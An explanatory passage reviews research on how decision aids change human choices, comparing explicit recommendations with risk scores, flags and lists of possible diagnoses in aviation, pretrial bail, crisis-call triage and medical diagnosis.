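A single recommendation can be worth having even if people miss many of its errors. Let g be the number of percentage points that right advice adds to a person's accuracy, l the number that wrong advice takes away, and e the share of cases in which the advice is wrong. The advice helps on average as long as

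(1 − e) × g > e × l

and it stops helping when e reaches g / (g + l).

In Cecil and colleagues' experiments, right advice raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average and wrong advice lowered it by about 10. The break-even error rate, above which advice does more harm than good, was about 32 percent. It ranged from 21 percent for personnel staff to 45 percent for students with 60 seconds per résumé. The actual error rate was 25 percent, so it is unsurprising that advice usually made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. The physicians and students who judged eardrums gained 16 points from right advice and lost 16 from wrong advice, so their break-even rate was 50 percent. Their aid was wrong in only 14 percent of cases, and their accuracy rose from 64 to 75 percent.

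The break-even rate also measures how well people choose when to follow advice. Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time on her own and follows the advice at random. Right advice helps her only in the 30 percent of cases where she would have been wrong, and wrong advice hurts her only in the 70 percent where she would have been right. Her break-even error rate is therefore 30 percent, the same as her own error rate, however often she follows the advice. The participants in the résumé experiments were wrong about 30 percent of the time unaided and had an average break-even rate of 32 percent, so they did hardly better than if they had decided at random when to follow the advice.

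An aid helps people who can't tell good advice from bad only if it is more accurate than they are, but someone who can spot the aid's errors may benefit even if it is less accurate than she is.

This arithmetic counts all errors equally, though errors often differ in how much harm they do. If each error that the advice introduces did five times as much harm as each error it prevents, the average break-even rate for the résumé experiments would fall from 32 to about 9 percent. The arithmetic also treats g and l as fixed, so it overstates the benefit of a more accurate aid if people check that aid less.

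### A recommendation compared with information

The experiments described so far compare good advice with bad advice, or advice with no advice, so they don't show whether people would have caught more errors if the aid had presented its output differently. Two older human-factors experiments, both with simulated aids, varied the form of the output.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people use a decision aid in a military simulation, where they had to decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One version of the aid only supplied relevant information. The other three supported the decision itself by listing all the possible pairings, the best three, or only the best one. Each version came in a more reliable and a less reliable form. When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did without it.

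When the more reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with all three kinds of decision support than with information alone. Longer lists did not prevent this loss, which counts against the hope that showing more options is enough to make people judge for themselves. However, the experiment was too small to settle whether three options are somewhat safer than one. When the less reliable aid was wrong, people did worse even if it had only given them information. An information display lets people choose for themselves, but it can't protect them when the information is wrong.

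Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots who fly into icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. In the study, 27 pilots in three groups of nine each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, another had a status display that identified the icing problem but left the response to the pilot, and the third had a command display that told them what to do.

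Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with commands and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A plausible explanation is that commands leave the pilot less to work out. A pilot who reads that ice is building up on the tail still has to think about how the aircraft should behave, and may notice that it is behaving differently. A pilot told to change the flaps or the power can do so without thinking about the ice at all. A bail recommendation similarly gives a judge an action to take.

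With more automation, people do better while it works and worse when it fails and they have to take over. Human-factors researchers compare this to felling trees, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The losses appear to grow most when the automation goes from analysing the situation to choosing the action, though only a few experiments have compared these two kinds of aid.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The break-even formula doesn't require perfect reliability, since a command display that is rarely wrong could still improve the average approach. But a wrong command near the ground can kill everyone on board, while a right one may only save a few seconds on an approach the pilot would have handled anyway, so the tolerable error rate for commands is very low.

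## Risk scores versus explicit recommendations

Courts, like designers of cockpit displays, can choose whether an aid describes a danger or recommends a response. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest on what terms the person can go home before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or demand money bail, and people who can't pay stay in jail. An aid can estimate for the judge how likely the person is to miss court or commit a new crime, and it can also recommend one of the two decisions.

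### How a score becomes a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, provides both risk scores and an explicit recommendation. It uses the person's age and eight items of criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. According to Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), it turns these into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, and flags some people for possible violence. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. New criminal activity means an arrest during release, so that score partly predicts what the police will do.

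A second component, the decision-making framework, converts the scores into advice on release, bail and supervision. Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026) that the scores work the same way everywhere, while each jurisdiction has its own framework to reflect local circumstances and values. Two counties could therefore give their judges opposite advice about people with identical scores without either making a calculation error.

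Choosing the cut-off is a value judgement. Suppose that 25 of every 100 people with a certain score would commit a crime if released. A county that releases all 100 accepts 25 crimes, and a county that jails all 100 prevents those crimes but also locks up 75 people who would not have committed one. The data can't show which is worse. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, likewise notes that a lower cut-off catches more of the people who would reoffend but wrongly labels more of those who would not.

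In some settings a ranking is enough. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives the example of a city with a fixed number of homes for people without housing, which works down a list from the most vulnerable until the homes run out. Bail has no such limit. A judge can demand money from everyone or from nobody, so whoever sets the cut-off also influences how many people go to jail.

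Turning a high score into advice to impose bail also assumes that bail would help. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone without conditions, and Imai and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how that person would respond to bail. They sort defendants into four types: "safe" defendants wouldn't reoffend with or without bail, "hopeless" defendants would reoffend either way, "preventable" defendants would reoffend only without bail, and "backlash" defendants would reoffend only with bail. Preventable and hopeless defendants can have the same high score, but bail prevents crime only by the preventable ones.

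### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. In Kentucky, judges had scores before they had recommendations. Albright studied bail decisions there between March 2011 and June 2013, when the state scored each person from 0 to 24 using a checklist that did not change. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A court officer interviewed the person, then described the case to a judge by phone within 24 hours of booking. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

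In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

The legislature was responding to a growing prison and jail population, and its cut-off shows how a recommendation can set a policy. It recommended lenient bail, Albright's term for a decision that requires no money, for cases scoring below 14 points. About 90 percent of cases qualified, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing.

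Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions. She left out offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of arresting, because that requirement could have changed which defendants came before the judges. She then made several comparisons, each meant to resolve a doubt left by the previous one.

She first compared risk groups over time. If something else had made judges more lenient in the summer of 2011, people at high risk should have benefited too. Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common for people at low or moderate risk, up from 31 percent, with no similar rise for people at high risk. The rates for the two groups had moved in parallel before the law, although there were fewer than three months of data to judge this.

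People at low and high risk differ in many ways, so Albright next looked at cases near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points has almost the same risk as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 came with a recommendation for lenient bail. The judge also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. These two differences also existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in lenient bail at the cut-off in both periods and subtracted one from the other. She did the same at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

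| Boundary | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Only 16 percent of people with 14 points received lenient bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 percent.

One problem remained. The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have begun to hear the level and the recommendation at the same time. Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate how often this happened. If judges who hadn't heard the levels before would have reacted to them like the others, the ratio of the two gaps there, 7.9 to 9.9, implies that judges already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. In the other 20 percent, the new label could account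 for some of the change. The effect of the recommendation alone is then

R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

where L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", in percentage points. L should not be negative, because a lower risk level is unlikely to make judges harsher. It also can't be very large, because the gap of 6.5 points before the law had to contain 80 percent of it, so L is at most about 8.1. The effect of the recommendation therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of 30 to 40 percent for people near the cut-off.

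This range accounts for the one confounding change in the law but not for chance. The earlier gaps are also imprecise because the period before the law was short. If judges had actually used the levels in 60 percent of cases, the same formula would give a lower end of about 2 points.

Albright's last comparison doesn't depend on the 80 percent. It covers people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. A judge can see that they are low risk without the label, so any change should come from the recommendation. Lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. Together with the first comparison, this is strong evidence that the recommendation had its own effect, although the size of that effect near the cut-off is uncertain.

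### Blame and other explanations

Kentucky judges already had the risk levels, so information about risk alone doesn't explain why the recommendation changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that it changed the consequences judges faced for a mistake. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is a visible mistake, while nobody can prove that it was a mistake to jail someone who would have behaved well. If the legislature recommended the release, the judge can point to that recommendation.

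In a simplified version of her model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct after release) × cost of blame > P(detention under money bail) × cost of detention

where both costs are costs to the judge. Suppose that half of the people who get money bail stay in jail, and that a judge minds the blame for a new crime five times as much as she minds detaining someone. She then demands money whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and people whose risk lies between 10 and 20 percent now get lenient bail. Her opinion of how dangerous they are has not changed.

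The model predicts more lenient bail for the groups with a recommendation and no change for the others, which is what Albright found. She also offers anecdotes. Judges in New York City said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that advice to be harsh could make leniency riskier for the decision-maker.

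But Albright tests the blame theory against only one rival, the theory that recommendations convey predictions, and there are others. The recommendation came from an elected legislature, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. It also made lenient bail the default. Even if a judge can depart from a default in two words, that small effort may matter in a decision that takes a few minutes. Judges could also have anchored on the recommendation, as the people who read résumés in Cecil and colleagues' experiments may have done. All these explanations predict more lenient bail for the same people.

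The increase among people with no risk factors fits the blame theory less well than the others. These defendants were the least likely to embarrass a judge, so judges had the least blame to avoid. A new default could easily have had a large effect on such routine cases. A sharper test would compare judges close to an election with judges who are not, since blame should matter more to the first group while a default should affect both about equally.

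Two other studies that Albright cites support an independent effect of recommendations but don't show what causes it. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used officials' errors in calculating recommended sentences. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the actual sentences, even though the errors contained no true information about the offender. Hausman (2024) studied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which decides whether to hold people while their immigration cases proceed. After the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release, the release rate fell by half. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, however, which may explain part of the fall.

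### Instructions and warnings about crisis calls

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that varied the wording of advice directly. The participants were 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers instructed them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

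One group received no advice, and the other four received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained to be either even-handed or biased. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice appeared either as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

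Without advice, neither clinicians nor the other participants called the police measurably more often for African-American or Muslim men. The researchers caution that stating race and religion openly might have put people on their guard, and that suggesting them through a name or an accent might have revealed more prejudice. With biased instructions, the odds that a clinician called the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. For the other participants, the figures were 1.55 and 1.72. If clinicians would call the police for 30 percent of white men, then at 1.54 times the odds they would call for about 40 percent of African-American men. With biased flags, neither group's decisions differed measurably by race or religion.

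Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that people did so. An odds ratio of 1 means that the suggestion had no influence.

| Participants | Instruction, even-handed model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, even-handed model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Other people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

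These figures are better evidence for the effect of wording than the results on race, where the uncertainty ranges for flags and instructions overlap. For clinicians with the biased model, the range for influence is 1.81 to 4.40 with instructions and 0.57 to 1.33 with flags.

People mostly weren't swayed by the biased flags because they ignored flags in general. Neither model's flags measurably influenced participants without clinical training. Clinicians responded to the even-handed model's flags, but about half as strongly on this scale as to its instructions. Weaker wording therefore protects people from bad advice but also reduces what they gain from good advice. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because it measured unequal treatment rather than whether people sent the right kind of help.

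The two displays also differed in more than wording, since the instruction to call either the police or medical help was always on the screen, while the flag appeared only when the model suspected violence. This could explain some of the difference in influence. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also have ignored the biased flags because they found it unreasonable that the biased model suggested the police more often. But clinicians who received instructions from the same model followed them.

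This experiment also shows that wording can influence decisions even without fear of blame. The participants were dealing with invented callers in an online survey, so they had no public to answer to and no career at risk, yet explicit recommendations influenced them far more than warnings did. Fear of blame may still add to the effect on elected judges.

### Courts that gave judges the whole assessment or nothing

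The form of the aid changed in Kentucky and in the crisis-call experiment. In the randomised trials of the PSA, by contrast, judges saw either both the scores and the recommendation or neither. These trials measure the combined effect of the two, but can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores.

The trial in the Dane County, Wisconsin, court described earlier ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found modest shifts towards the PSA's recommendations. For people with the second-highest score for new criminal activity, release without a cash payment fell from 58 to 45 percent, and bail of up to $500 rose from 19 to 30 percent.

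The outcomes hardly differed. Police made a new arrest in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, and missed hearings, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have been poor at separating high from low risk, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also do little to change behaviour. The researchers estimated that only about 5 percent of the people arrested would misbehave if released without payment but not if they had to pay a small bail.

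Ben-Michael and colleagues found a further reason in the interim data from this trial, about 1,900 cases. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved after release, or released someone who then misbehaved. Seeing the recommendation did not improve the judge's accuracy. The recommendations on their own were significantly less accurate than the judge at predicting missed hearings and violent crime, and they tended to call for cash bail needlessly. Among cases where the judge had not seen the PSA, it recommended cash in 21 percent where the judge released the person without payment, and the judge demanded cash in 9 percent where the PSA recommended release. The results give no evidence that the judge could tell the PSA's good advice from its bad advice.

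In the Utah trial, judges in four counties made the first decision from documents, without a hearing. They read the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal record they chose to look up. They also had the PSA for randomly chosen defendants. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests.

Utah's judges were much stricter than the PSA. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release on a promise to return, judges required no cash from about 20 percent when they did not see its advice and about 28 percent when they did. They rarely released anyone whom the PSA did not recommend for release, whether or not they saw its advice.

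The PSA therefore had different effects in the two places. In both trials it recommended release without payment in just under two thirds of cases. The Dane County judge already released about 75 percent of people this way, and the PSA changed which people they were but not how many. In Utah the rate was about 18 percent without the PSA and 24 percent with it. As in Kentucky, whether a recommendation makes a court more lenient or only changes who gets which decision depends on how far the cut-off is from what judges already do.

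The rearrest figures from Utah don't show whether the extra releases were good decisions. In the group without the PSA, people who had to post cash were arrested again within two years in 14 percent of cases where the PSA would have recommended release, and in 23 percent where it would not. So the recommendations distinguish higher from lower risk to some extent. But, as in Dane County, nobody knows how those who had to pay would have behaved if they had not had to. Imai and colleagues also show that how well a system performs depends on what one counts as a good decision. Someone who cares only about what a person would do after release may rate it differently from someone who also regrets imposing bail that prevented nothing. They report that the two approaches led to substantively different results in Utah.

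Other field evidence points to small effects. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that most jurisdictions treat the tools' recommendations as advisory, that judges often ignore them, and that the tools have done little to reduce money bail and detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies that found somewhat less incarceration after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

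Much of the apparent conflict between this and the Kentucky result comes from the units used. Near the cut-off in Kentucky, the recommendation changed about 5 or 6 decisions in every 100, similar to the rise in the judge's agreement with the recommendation in Dane County. The Kentucky change was an increase of 30 to 40 percent because so few people near the cut-off had been getting lenient bail. Only Kentucky's average increase of 15 percentage points for all low- and moderate-risk defendants is clearly larger, and there the advice came from a statute.

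### Judges who override the advice

Judges often reject recommendations, and they may have good reasons. A judge can read that a defendant is being treated for an addiction, which a checklist of past convictions leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether judges improved decisions by overriding recommendations, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool gave judges two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and further information that the tool did not use. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

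A strict judge may seem skilled only because she releases few people, so few can misbehave. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. If a judge released 80 people in 100, they asked how many of the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest would have misbehaved. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release will match it exactly, so she can do better or worse only by ranking people differently.

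The other difficulty is that some of those 80 people were in jail, where they couldn't miss court or commit a crime outside. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the outcomes in their cases show roughly how the whole group would behave. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone below that score.

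On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The successful judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who were similar by its measures. The successful judges seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also gave too much weight to details such as an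 out-of-state address, which predicts little.

The judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Albright suggests that such a reaction could reflect fear of blame, because a shocking crime makes the public more likely to notice a lenient judge's mistakes. Angelova and colleagues read it as an overreaction to a vivid event that has no bearing on the next defendant's risk. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Training might help a judge who misjudges the risk, while a judge who fears blame may need the protection that a recommendation provides.

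These results don't show that judges should always follow the advice. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the good ones, so a court couldn't simply let the best 10 percent override the advice and forbid the rest. Much also depends on the tool, since in Dane County the judge was more accurate than the recommendations, while in this city the algorithm was more accurate than most judges.

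Every judge in the city had both the scores and the recommendation, so the study can't show whether judges would have overridden less often, or with better results, if they had seen only the scores. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to detention, but the score also rose from 5 to 6 there. In Kentucky, about half of the gap at the equivalent point predated the recommendations.

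Overrides are harder to assess at sentencing, where a judge may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on Virginia, which in 2003 introduced a risk tool that recommended keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from its advice. They were more lenient than recommended with some offenders, depending on their age, marital status and employment, and gave longer sentences to Black offenders. The racial pattern may reflect bias, but leniency towards the young is less clearly a mistake, since a judge may think young people deserve less punishment even if they are more likely to reoffend.

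Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the advice. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed something dangerous about the people they imprisoned, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

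The recommendations in Virginia lost influence over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as evidence against the fear that judges will come to rely on such tools automatically. The decline also means that an experiment lasting a few months could overstate how much a recommendation will change decisions once judges are used to it.

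## Lists of possible diagnoses given to physicians

A physician can't choose the right diagnosis if it never occurs to her, whereas a judge at a bail hearing already knows the few possible outcomes. Physicians call the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms a differential diagnosis. A differential-diagnosis generator is a program that produces such a list from a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood, so its output is a kind of option menu.

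### How a program ranks diagnoses

A simple generator multiplies two numbers for each condition: how common it is among patients with the same complaint, and how often people who have it show the same findings. The product is the number of patients whose findings the condition would explain. The table does this with invented figures for the man whose chest pain has spread to his back.

| Cause | Cases per 1,000 patients with chest pain | Share of these cases with his findings | Cases with his findings |
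|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 100 | 2% | 2.00 |
| Clot in the lung | 20 | 5% | 1.00 |
| Aortic dissection | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Inflammation around the heart | 10 | 2.5% | 0.25 |

Four patients in 1,000 have findings like his, and two of those four are having a heart attack, so the program gives a heart attack a 50 percent chance and lists it first. Aortic dissection fits his findings much better than a heart attack does but is much rarer, and it comes third with 19 percent. A list of only two diagnoses would leave it out.

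Many newer programs learn from past records which findings go with which diagnoses. Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, describe one that K Health uses in its online clinic. The patient types in a complaint and answers about 25 questions in a chat of around five minutes. Models that each cover a group of related conditions then estimate what the patient might have, and the clinician sees up to five diagnoses at the start of the visit. The list could include only the 156 common conditions that the models covered.

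A list of possible diagnoses should counter premature closure, because the physician sees alternatives before settling on one. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, cite earlier research in which novices who came up with more possible diagnoses were more accurate and a simple checklist of diagnoses helped medical students. They also expect two problems. Physicians usually investigate about three diagnoses, so they may pass over the right one on a list of twenty. They also sometimes don't think about what the list has left out.

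### A trial with and without the list

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested how an AI's list of possible diagnoses affected the accuracy of 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician read 16 case histories, which a program had compiled by interviewing real patients, and had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. An answer counted as right if it included the right diagnosis. Half of the physicians also saw the ten diagnoses that the AI rated most likely. The researchers chose the cases so that this list included the right diagnosis in exactly eight of them.

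| Cases | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84% | 73% |
| Right diagnosis not on the list | 31% | 39% |
| All 16 cases | 57% | 56% |

The list appears to have raised diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points when it contained the right diagnosis and lowered it by 8 when it did not. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out because the researchers had set the list to contain the right diagnosis in half the cases. Chance could explain either difference, however. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise from 60 to 75 percent, and their confidence interval for the overall effect runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 12. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because their main test treated the 176 answers in each group as independent although they came from only 11 physicians.

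If we take the two differences at face value, the list helps on average when its coverage is above roughly 40 percent. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* reports coverage in practice at the hospital that had supplied the case histories. The top-ten list contained the final diagnosis for 45 percent of 381 patients who came without an appointment and were later admitted, and this rate did not clearly improve over three years. At that coverage, physicians would gain less than one percentage point from the list. Coverage was below 30 percent for uncommon diseases and unusual presentations, so the list could do more harm than good for the patients whose diagnoses physicians are most likely to miss.

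Harada and colleagues report in their abstract that having the right diagnosis on the list had the greatest positive effect on accuracy, with an odds ratio of 7.7. Most of this comes from differences between the cases. Physicians who never saw a list were also far more accurate on the cases where it contained the right diagnosis (73 percent, against 39 percent on the others), presumably because those cases were easy for both people and the program.

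### Where the physicians' diagnoses came from

In their second paper, Harada and colleagues counted how many of the physicians' diagnoses matched an entry on the AI's list. With the list, 70 percent matched, compared with 55 percent without it. The difference was 10 percentage points for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first, 18 for the second and 19 for the third, so the list influenced their alternatives more than their first choice.

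The two groups wrote almost the same number of diagnoses, 490 with the list and 485 without, so the list mostly replaced ideas that physicians would have had themselves. The limit of three diagnoses partly explains this, since most physicians filled nearly all the spaces. But interns with the list filled 94 percent of the spaces, compared with 83 percent for interns without it, so the list did add diagnoses for them.

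This replacement led to more missing-option errors in the eight cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis. In those cases, a physician could be right only with a diagnosis that was not on the list. Physicians who saw the list wrote 107 such diagnoses, and 27 (25 percent) were right. Physicians without the list wrote 149, and 34 (23 percent) were right. Physicians with the list were about as accurate when they thought of diagnoses themselves, but they did so less often.

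The results of Harada and colleagues give no sign that physicians trusted the list less when it was wrong. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, 56 percent of diagnoses by physicians who saw it matched it, compared with 40 percent for physicians who had not seen it, a difference of 16 points. When it contained the right diagnosis, the figures were 84 and 71 percent, a difference of 13 points. Harada and colleagues suggest that physicians could tell to some degree when the list was wrong, because their diagnoses matched it less often in those cases, but the same was true of physicians who had not seen it.

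The list influenced interns most. With it, 79 percent of their diagnoses matched an entry, compared with 53 percent without it. For attending physicians, who had finished their training, the figures were 64 and 56 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Interns also more often made what Harada and colleagues call a commission error, writing down only wrong diagnoses from the list. They did so in 25 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for attending physicians.

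*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study published in September 2026, found a clearer benefit. Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with AI help and 65 percent without it. After adjustment, the gain was 12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 23. This is consistent with the Japanese result, because an assistant that often suggests the right diagnosis can help physicians who would gain nothing from one that misses it half the time.

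### Showing the list early or late

A physician who already has a diagnosis in mind may accept only suggestions that agree with it. If so, a list should help her more at the start of a consultation than at the end. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) tested this in a randomised trial in which family doctors diagnosed computer-simulated patients. Doctors who saw possible diagnoses early were more accurate than doctors who saw none, while late suggestions brought no clear improvement. A separate trial with family physicians in Greece also found that early suggestions improved accuracy.

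Sibbald and colleagues (2022) tested Isabel, a commercial diagnosis generator, with medical students, residents and practising physicians. Some used it after reading only the patient's main complaint, and others after reading the full case. Those who used it early considered more additional diagnoses, but the chance that the right diagnosis was among their candidates rose by about the same amount in both groups.

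Kueper (2023), in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, describes a study of knee scans and electrocardiograms in which physicians who saw the AI's advice first ended up more accurate than those who made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing it. She cautions that this may not carry over to primary care, where there are many more possible diagnoses and the AI may not know all of them.

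Her doubt matters because an early list can anchor a physician's thinking. In the Japanese trial, most interns said they checked the list soon after reading the case, while most residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses first. The interns also followed wrong entries more often. This could be because they checked the list earlier or because they were less experienced, since the researchers did not assign the order at random. To settle this, a trial would have to vary both when physicians see the list and whether it contains the right diagnosis. Showing the list early should help most when lists usually contain the right diagnosis and do the most harm when they often miss it.

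### Different outputs for the same skin lesion

Tschandl and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of presenting AI output to clinicians who were diagnosing skin lesions from images. One display gave a probability for every possible diagnosis, another gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, and another showed similar images with known diagnoses. Of these three, only the first measurably improved clinicians' accuracy, and the least experienced clinicians gained the most.

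The clinicians' task partly explains why the full set of probabilities did best. They had to name the specific diagnosis, and the probability of malignancy doesn't distinguish one kind of cancer from another. The result might have been different if they had only needed to decide whether to remove the lesion. Even when shown every diagnosis, clinicians at all levels, including experts, did worse when the researchers made the AI's output wrong.

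### Agreement in 102,059 virtual visits

These trials used prepared cases. Zeltzer and colleagues studied real patients at K Health's online clinic, where 133 clinicians handled 102,059 visits between October 2022 and January 2023. The clinician chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2 percent of visits and the top-ranked one in 60.9 percent. The lists had a median of two entries.

The 84.2 percent measures how often clinicians and the AI agreed, not how accurate the AI was. A clinician who picked at random from every list would agree with it 100 percent of the time. In the Japanese trial, physicians with the list chose their first diagnosis from it in 80 percent of cases, although it contained the right diagnosis in only half of the cases. Physicians who never saw the list named one of its entries first in 70 percent of cases. Physicians can therefore agree with a list often even when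 it frequently omits the right diagnosis, and much of that agreement can arise without any influence from the list.

At K Health, clinicians saw the list before they decided, and there was no comparison group without it. In their systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the 84.2 percent as concordance. They point out that a clinician's choice can't be an independent check on the AI when the clinician has seen its answer.

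The mix of patients also raised the figure. Bladder infections alone made up a fifth of the visits, and clinicians chose a listed diagnosis in 98.9 percent of them, compared with 32.9 percent for asthma. Kueper notes that the conditions with the highest agreement are generally easier for people to diagnose, and that the AI never suggested 12 of the 71 less common diagnoses she examined. The researchers also excluded visits in which the clinician recorded several diagnoses or only a vague one, and these probably include many of the harder cases.

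For a more independent standard, Zeltzer and colleagues had three clinicians review 220 of the cases without seeing the AI's list or the original diagnosis. At least two of them agreed on a diagnosis in 201 cases, and that diagnosis was on the AI's list in all 201. The AI ranked it first in 129, and the original clinician had chosen it in 137.

In the accuracy formula for menus, coverage was 100 percent, and clinicians picked the right option only 68 percent of the time. They would have done almost as well (64 percent) by accepting the top entry in every case. But the three reviewers read only the AI's interview with the patient, while the original clinician had spoken to the patient and may have known something the reviewers didn't in some of the 64 disagreements. The AI relied on the same interview as the reviewers, which probably also makes the coverage look better than it was.

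The researchers argue that clinicians did not rely on the AI too much, because reviewers who had not seen the AI's list chose diagnoses from it about as often as the clinicians did. This is some evidence against a strong influence, but it doesn't rule one out, because clinicians who had learned more from the patient should have departed from the list more often than the reviewers did, and seeing the list may have kept them from doing so. K Health funded the study, and all but one of its eight authors had received pay or fees from the company and held its stock or options.

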